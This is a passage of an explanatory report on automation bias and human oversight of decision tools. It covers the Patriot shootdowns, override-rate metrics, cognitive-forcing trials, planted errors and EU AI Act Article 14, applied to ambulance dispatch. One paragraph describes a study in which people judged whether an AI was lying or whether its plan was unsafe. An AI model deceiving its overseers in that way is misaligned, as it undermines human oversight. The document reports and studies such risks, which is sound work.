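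The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence and had about a minute to decide. It traced the error to several earlier failures. The system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats in general and had taught them too little about spotting false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

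The crew had the authority to hold fire but almost nothing on which to base their own judgement. Their one independent check depended on equipment in the aircraft that was probably broken. The case is therefore a better example of an organisation arranging for its operators to defer than of operators being careless.

A task force of the US Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion in 2005. The Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software. That suits a heavy missile attack, when hesitation could be fatal. But in Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that fired at every target would have been wrong nearly a third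 of the time. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) recounts that the system reported a ballistic missile and the crew was ordered to bring the launchers to ready. The crew thought they would still have to decide whether to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

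Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's use of the Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, the air-defence system on many of its ships. They conclude that organisations can use similar technology in very different ways, and describe the Army's practice as biased towards the system and the Navy's as biased towards the human. Human control can also fail under stress. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis data correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. If a service responded to the Patriot shootings by telling its crews to distrust their displays, it could cause a disaster like the Vincennes shooting.

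### Why override rates mislead

Organisations that worry about deference often count overrides. The override rate doesn't show whether the operator is exercising judgement, although zero looks bad and 10% looks healthy. Suppose a tool makes 100 suggestions, each a choice between two options, and 10 are wrong.

| Operator | Overrides | Wrong suggestions caught | Right suggestions kept | Correct decisions |
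|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 90 |
| Overrides 10 at random | 10 | 1 of 10 | 81 of 90 | 82 |
| Overrides the 10 wrong ones | 10 | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 100 |

The last two operators have the same override rate, but one does much worse than the tool alone and the other is perfect. A manager who demanded more overrides could cause the operator in the first row to perform like the one in the second.

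It is better to record separately how often the operator overrides wrong suggestions and how often they override right ones. Someone who can't tell good suggestions from bad will override both equally often, as the random operator does at 10% each. The further apart the two rates are, the better the operator can tell good suggestions from bad. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, converts this gap into a measure of discrimination that doesn't depend on how willing the operator is to override.

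An operator who can tell good suggestions from bad may still do worse than one who accepts everything. Suppose an operator catches 6 of the 10 errors but also rejects 9 of the 90 right suggestions. They are using judgement, because they override 60% of the bad suggestions and only 10% of the good ones, but they end with 87 correct decisions, three fewer than if they had accepted everything. A single accuracy figure would not show that this operator needs to override less often, while one who defers entirely needs to start forming a view.

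When a tool rarely makes errors, it is hard to measure how often operators catch them. With only 10 errors on record, an operator who caught 6 might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. For a more precise estimate, the organisation needs a long record or has to plant errors.

Overall accuracy is even less informative. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, address this in designing job tests that let candidates use AI. They call the score that someone would get by simply sending in the AI's output the *AI floor*. If c is the floor and F is the chance that the person can do the human part of the task, the chance of success is

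P = c + (1 − c) × F.

If a tool is right 90% of the time, an operator who can't catch any of its errors still scores 90%, and one who catches half of them scores 95%. Peh and colleagues show that such a floor, c, multiplies the information each task gives about an operator who scores P by 1 − c/P. For the operator who scores 95%, that is 1 − 0.90/0.95, or about 5%. An organisation would therefore need about 19 times as many cases to judge that operator as precisely as on similar tasks that the tool could not do alone. The formula assumes that people never make the tool's answer worse, but operators can. Updating the tool also changes the floor, so scores from before and after an update are not comparable.

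### How much of the outcome is the operator's

Douer and Meyer (2020), in *The Responsibility Quantification Model of Human Interaction With Automation*, measure how much of the outcome depends on the operator at all. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Let H(Z) be the uncertainty about the final decision before anyone knows the tool's suggestion, and H(Z | T) the uncertainty that remains once the suggestion is known. For a tool that only makes suggestions, the operator's share of responsibility is

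H(Z | T) / H(Z).

When the operator defers entirely, anyone who knows the system's suggestion also knows the decision, so the operator's share of responsibility is 0. The share is 1 if the decision is unrelated to the suggestion. This share measures causal responsibility, and a court might still hold an operator with a share of 0 liable.

If the tool suggests each option equally often and the overrides are spread evenly between them, both operators with 10 overrides have a share of about 0.47, although one makes 82 correct decisions and the other 100. The measure detects influence, whether good or bad. It is also not a percentage of decisions. Under the same assumptions, following a tool 86% of the time, as the analysts did, gives a share of about 0.58, which could be misread as a good deal of independence.

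Douer and Meyer's model also implies that a sensible operator whose tool is much better than they are at the task will have little responsibility, because they will rarely have reason to depart from its suggestions. Their later laboratory experiments (2021) broadly supported the model, except that people who were poor at the task relied too little on a much better system and so took on more responsibility than they should have. A low share of responsibility may therefore reflect a good tool and an operator who recognises that it is good.

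A deployment service could separate these cases by having the tool choose at random which plan to display when two plans tie, as 3, 3, 2 and 3, 2, 3 do if the North has room for only three ambulances. Suppose dispatchers send out the displayed plan 95% of the time, whichever it is. Each plan is then used 90 percentage points more often when it is displayed than when the other is, a larger effect than in the trial with analysts. On an ordinary evening this gap is harmless, since neither plan is better. On the evening of a festival in the South, dispatchers who know about it should send 3, 2, 3 whichever plan they see, and the gap should almost disappear. If it stays at 90 points, they are not using what they know about the festival.

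## Design measures that keep the operator's judgement in the decision

If dispatchers send out whatever plan is on the screen, even when they know something the tool doesn't, their service can change the software, the working rules or both. Designers have proposed many ways to help operators catch wrong suggestions. The same measures can lead operators to reject right suggestions, so a fair test has to count both effects:

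change in accuracy = (share of suggestions that are wrong × gain on those) − (share that are right × loss on those).

A measure that helps with an unreliable tool can therefore do harm with a reliable one.

### Planning before seeing the suggestion

*Cognitive forcing* is any procedure that makes operators think before they rely on a tool. In deployment work, the obvious version is to have operators record a plan before they see the suggestion. They can then compare the suggestion with their own plan, which it could not have anchored.

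In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three kinds of cognitive forcing with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the meals it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. With cognitive forcing, participants either made a decision first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

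| Picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the success rate when the AI was wrong, though people without any AI still did much better on those meals. Over all the meals, it made no significant difference. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, and a rough calculation from the averages suggests that forcing lowered success when the AI was right from about 72% to 67%, offsetting the gain.

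With a tool that is wrong only 2% of the time, the same gain of 19 points and loss of 5 points would lower accuracy by about 4.5 points. Forcing could still be worthwhile if errors are serious. Suppose again that following a wrong plan wastes 300 minutes of driving and rejecting a right one wastes 5. Forcing would then save about 0.9 minutes per suggestion, but a dispatcher needs longer than that to write a plan. Buçinca and colleagues propose using it only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, which for a dispatcher would be the unusual evenings.

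Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. When the AI was wrong, the rate at which they found the best replacement rose from 2% to 11%. The rate for other participants rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Results did not differ significantly among the three forcing designs, so the experiment provides no evidence that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

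### A trial in which deciding first did not help

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested cognitive forcing on 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. Half saw the AI's answer first, while the other half gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then change it. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy as 96%, but it was right on only 90% of the first ten recordings, and its accuracy fell to 60%, 50% and finally 0% in the later blocks. In the last block, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording.

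Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the physicians who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

The trial provides no evidence that deciding first helped and only weak evidence that it did harm, because scores varied widely within each group of 24. A rough calculation from that variation suggests that the effect of deciding first in the last block could plausibly be anywhere from a 2-point gain to a 27-point loss.

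The results probably differ partly because Buçinca's participants could check the AI more easily than the physicians could. The participants saw a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised, so anyone who had already looked for the main source of carbohydrate could notice that it was missing. The physicians saw only "normal" or "abnormal", with no reasons to compare with their own.

The stated accuracy of 96% probably mattered too. Suppose a physician answering a yes-or-no question is right 80% of the time, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their mistakes are independent. The physician should expect to be right and the AI wrong in 0.80 × 0.04 = 3.2% of all cases, and the reverse in 0.96 × 0.20 = 19.2%. The AI would then be right in 86% of disagreements, so a physician who believed the instructions had good reason to switch to its answer.

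The physicians' confidence ratings fit this explanation. The group that decided first became less confident in their first answers over the blocks, although those answers did not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians came to doubt themselves more than the AI.

People do not always give up their first answer so readily. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a study of prescribing in which clinicians abandoned a correct initial judgement after wrong advice in about 5% of cases. A dispatcher may also be better placed than the physicians, because a note saying "festival, 4 extra calls" gives them something specific to look for in the tool's data. A dispatcher who writes only "2, 1, 5" will be left wondering whether to trust their own answer or the tool's, much as the physicians were.

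### Several alternatives

Showing operators several alternatives makes them compare the options rather than just accept or reject a single suggestion. Layton therefore proposed that flight-planning software display the best route on each side of a storm.

A trial described in RheumNow's *Can EMR Treatment Suggestions Improve Decision Making* supports the idea. Physicians considered a referral for hip surgery and an opioid prescription for back pain, and decided whether to keep or change the current treatment. Those who saw two to four alternatives in the health record made better decisions than those who saw one. But if all the added alternatives were appropriate, part of the gain may come simply from having more appropriate options to pick. Someone choosing at random would switch from the current treatment half the time with one alternative and 80% of the time with four.

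Results are worse when most of the options are wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had 416 people judge questions such as whether an AI was lying or whether its plan was unsafe. Some worked alone, and others saw up to three candidate answers from an AI, in random order, each with a short argument. For each question, the researchers took the most common answer from three people.

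On questions that the AI got wrong, these groups were right 36.7% of the time without help but only 20.6% with the candidate answers. They gained 7.3 points on questions that the AI got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% without help and 61.7% with it). When the AI's top answer was wrong but another on the list was correct, people picked the correct one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another. The researchers did not assign people to the conditions at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

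A list of the top three plans would help the dispatcher only by luck. Under the tool's forecast of 6, 3 and 3 calls, the best plan is 4, 2, 2, with 3, 3, 2 and 3, 2, 3 tied for second. The last of these suits the festival, but the dispatcher couldn't tell that from the list. Showing one plan for each assumption, such as "if the South has 3 calls" and "if the South has 7", would be more useful.

### Stated uncertainty

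A tool can also show how likely it is to be wrong, so that operators know when to check, but it is hard to find a figure that applies to the case in front of them. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) reports an experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. Showing how the AI had performed on similar past cases improved decisions, especially when it was confident but wrong, while stating its overall accuracy did not.

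An overall accuracy figure can also go out of date, as it did for the physicians listening to heart sounds. A dispatcher can't tell from "98% accurate" how well the system performs during festivals, but "too low on 4 of the last 5 event nights" would give them a good reason to check the South.

The tool can produce that second message only if its data identify tonight as an event night. If festivals are missing from the data, the tool will match this evening with ordinary Saturdays and report an excellent record. Stated uncertainty therefore works best for weaknesses that the tool's data can reveal, and the operator's private information concerns the weaknesses that the data miss.

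### Explanations

An explanation meant to help operators spot faulty reasoning can instead lead them to accept a suggestion, because they may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the tool is competent. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, with tasks that included judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and results were no better than when people saw the answer alone.

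Jabbour's experiment with clinicians shows that explanations may also fail to undo the damage from a bad prediction. Bihorac reports that highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray the biased AI had used did little to restore the clinicians' accuracy.

Fluent written explanations from language models can greatly improve or worsen people's judgement. In a diagnosis experiment described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, such explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points from the same starting level, the explanations do more harm than good unless the AI is right at least 62% of the time. The physicians in the experiment kept their accuracy even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale, but wrong advice has often misled doctors elsewhere, so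 it would be unwise to count on physicians to resist it.

An explanation is most useful when checking it is easier than redoing the task. The dispatcher can check "6 calls, because the last three Saturdays had 5, 6 and 7" by looking up those Saturdays. But an explanation of the South's forecast would describe the data the tool used, which don't include the festival. A list of what the tool leaves out would be more helpful in that case.

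### Evidence without a verdict

Another option is to show operators the evidence a tool has found but not its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Participants judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, were factually accurate. A separate AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict.

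The automated fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while the majority judgement of people working without help was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest, people were right more often, 71.3% to 60.5%. Having people decide those sentences and the fact-checker decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried nine kinds of assistance on the difficult sentences, with a different group of people for each kind. The table shows how often individual participants were right.

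| What participants saw | When the fact-checker was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71% | 62% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no assistance |

Quotations without a verdict were the only assistance that helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score, but no reasoning, also led people to over-rely on it. In a "debate" version, people saw one AI-generated argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. This caused no over-reliance but did not help either, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people may have ignored it.

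Combining the fact-checker with people who saw the quotations brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of that last gain of 2 points, because the researchers collected the unassisted judgements first and the assisted ones later, from a pool that could include people who had already done the task. In a later round, people without assistance had improved so much that the quotations no longer made a significant difference. In that round, showing people the full output with a confidence score made them less accurate than giving them no help.

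The other half of the method, giving people only the cases where the AI is unsure, has not worked reliably elsewhere. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures. Even when they used the best rule for each combination to choose between the human's answer and the AI's, the chosen answers scored on average 0.3 points lower than the better of the two alone.

In dispatch, withholding the system's recommendation would mean showing the dispatcher the recent calls in each district before suggesting any allocation. Once the dispatcher has settled on a forecast, the software can still calculate the plan.

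### Planted errors

An organisation can insert deliberate errors to test whether operators catch them. In airport security, software adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real luggage, then displays a message telling the screener that the weapon was fictional. Ambulance dispatch software could occasionally show a plan that the service knew to be bad, then replace it with the real suggestion before any ambulance moved.

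Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, recommends that executives who report human oversight as a safeguard should measure how often reviewers catch planted errors and set thresholds at which the machine must defer. The paper is a commentary and reports no trial of this proposal.

Testing operators with deliberate errors can reveal how much their accuracy depends on the system being right. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. A hospital that looked only at its normal results could easily miss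 such a gap, because the wrong suggestions would be rare and unlabelled.

If an operator catches 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 45% and 74%. This is a much more informative estimate than one from waiting for ten natural errors. Planting errors also counters the slow loss of vigilance that a reliable tool causes. If a service replaces 50 of every 1,000 suggestions with bad ones, and the tool is wrong in 2% of the rest, about 7% of the suggestions a dispatcher sees will be wrong.

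Planting errors may lead dispatchers to expect more errors and reject more good plans, so the service has to track those rejections as well. The planted errors also have to resemble the tool's real ones. A plan that sends all 8 ambulances to the Centre tests very little because the error is obvious. It would be better to hide a known road closure from the tool and see whether the dispatcher notices the problem in the resulting plan.

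### Accountability

People who expect to justify a decision have a reason to check it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using simulated flights like their earlier ones. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors. This is direct evidence that accountability can reduce automation bias, but the students had no patients or passengers at risk.

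Holding operators accountable can also add to the pressure to agree with the tool. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes a 2024 policy from the body that represents US medical boards, which holds the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". Yet *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that physicians who disagree with an AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

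A service can reduce this pressure by asking for the same short explanation whether the dispatcher follows the tool's plan or changes it. If only changes need a reason, approving the plan is easier than changing it. The service should also judge the explanation by what the dispatcher knew and checked, because a sensible plan can still turn out badly.

### Workload limits and practice without the tool

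None of these measures works if operators have no time for them. The EDPS tells organisations to provide enough time for review, but the right amount depends on the task. Suppose a dispatcher can spare an hour of an eight-hour shift for checking, and a proper check takes two minutes. They can judge 30 suggestions, or one every 16 minutes. A tool that proposes a change every two minutes produces 240 in the same shift. The service has to make the tool propose changes less often or let it make some of them without review.

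The second choice would be more honest than asking for approvals that nobody has time to consider, but it needs another safeguard. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes Price's proposal that developers test medical AI with minimal oversight from clinicians, and that experts then spot-check it or audit random samples once it is in use. An ambulance service could similarly review a random sample of the tool's minor moves in depth. This would reveal recurring faults, but too late to stop any particular bad move.

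Regular practice without the tool is meant to preserve planning skills. The evidence that it does so is indirect and comes mainly from research on colonoscopy and airline pilots. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking than with the hand-flying, so practice for dispatchers should include forecasting and allocating as well as operating the radio. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that requiring people to make their own judgement before they see the AI's answer may also help to preserve skill, although it did not improve accuracy in their trial.

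Dispatchers can practise on past evenings, when a worse plan harms nobody. The service already knows which calls came, so the feedback is immediate.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

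- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely.

The EU AI Act mentions automation bias particularly in connection with systems that make recommendations for people to decide on. Article 26 requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

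The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that dispatch emergency services or set priorities for dispatching them. The dispatcher's tool probably qualifies, although positioning ambulances before calls arrive is less clear. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including emergency dispatch, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

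The power to override is essential, but Article 14 sets no standard for how often overseers should catch errors. Its requirement on awareness of automation bias is weaker still, because awareness alone does not prevent the bias. A reminder to look for other signs of fire did not stop the simulator pilots from shutting down an engine. A provider could satisfy the wording with a warning in the manual, but the evidence gives little reason to expect that to work.

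The 2025 EDPS paper covers practice in more detail, though it offers no legal interpretation. It calls oversight *meaningful* only if a person's involvement improves the system's decisions, and *effective* only if it tangibly improves outcomes. It also lists assumptions that organisations should not make, including that automation leaves human judgement unaffected, that people and machines work better together, and that operators have real authority and means to override the system.

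The paper's practical recommendations include training, decent working conditions, audits, sample checks and feedback from the people affected by the decisions. It also recommends that systems explain their decisions, yet it lists the belief that explanations improve oversight as a flawed assumption. Both positions are defensible if operators need an explanation to check a decision, but having one doesn't prove that they have checked it.

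### Do oversight rules legitimise bad tools?

Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they require checks that, according to the research, people cannot perform reliably. He also found that, because the policies are based on the assumption that these checks work, they give governments a reason to adopt flawed or controversial tools that they might otherwise have had to reject. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the frontline worker instead of the agency or the vendor. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) cites Madeleine Elish's term for such a worker, a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

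Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency went ahead.

Johann Laux accepts much of the same evidence but concludes in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that institutions should assume overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives, and design oversight accordingly. His principles include justifying decisions, making them collectively, renewing overseers' mandates periodically and allowing challenges in court. The EDPS includes this approach in its practical advice.

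The research on child protection is also evidence against the strongest version of Green's first point. Call workers in Allegheny County caught many faulty scores, and more of those errors would have got through without them. But this supports oversight where somebody has shown that it works, which is what Green asks agencies to do. His second point therefore still holds. If an agency has never measured whether its operators catch errors, their presence should not count in favour of the tool.

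### A procedure for the ambulance dispatcher

An ambulance service can combine the best-supported measures into a procedure for planning a shift. The evidence for each step comes from other tasks, so the service would need to test the whole procedure on its own dispatchers.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The dispatcher reads a list of what the tool's data include and leave out. | Some. In the online research on forecasting product demand, telling people what the algorithm used reduced errors. |
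| 2. The dispatcher writes a forecast for each district, with a reason for anything unusual. | Mixed. Cognitive forcing helped people catch errors in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, but not in the trial by Schlicker and colleagues. |
| 3. The tool shows recent calls in each district, without a forecast or plan. | Some. Evidence without a verdict helped Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers until they had more practice. |
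| 4. The tool shows its forecast, and the dispatcher corrects it only where they have information that it lacks. | Some. A similar rule reduced errors in the product-demand research. |
| 5. The tool calculates one plan from its original forecast and one from the corrected forecast, and scores both plans under each. | Little. Results for showing alternatives are mixed, and none of the experiments tested this version. |
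| 6. The dispatcher chooses a plan and writes a sentence explaining why, whether or not they followed the tool. | Some. Accountability reduced automation bias among students. |
| 7. The next day, the service compares both forecasts with the calls that came. | Untested as a safeguard, but necessary for measuring whether corrections help. |
| 8. Every month, the dispatcher plans several past evenings without the tool and faces a few planted errors. | Indirect for practice. Planted errors are a good way to measure catch rates but unproven as a way to improve them. |

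On the evening of the festival, the dispatcher sees in step 1 that the tool has no data on events. They write down their own estimates of 3, 2 and 7 calls, with "festival" beside the South. In step 3, they see from the call records that the North has recently had about 6 calls an evening, so they drop their own figure of 3. They ring the organisers, confirm the crowd, and add 4 calls to the tool's forecast for the South.

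The tool then displays two plans. If the festival brings the extra calls, the original plan of 4, 2, 2 would leave the South with 3.5 calls per ambulance, while the new plan of 3, 2, 3 would leave no district above 2.3. If the extra calls never come, the busiest district would have 2 calls per ambulance under the new plan and 1.5 under the original. The dispatcher can see that this increase is small, and sends 3, 2, 3.

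If the full procedure takes ten minutes, a service has time for it at the start of a shift. On ordinary evenings, the service could do only the first two steps and compare the forecasts. For changes every few minutes, it would have to rely on the workload limit and the audits.
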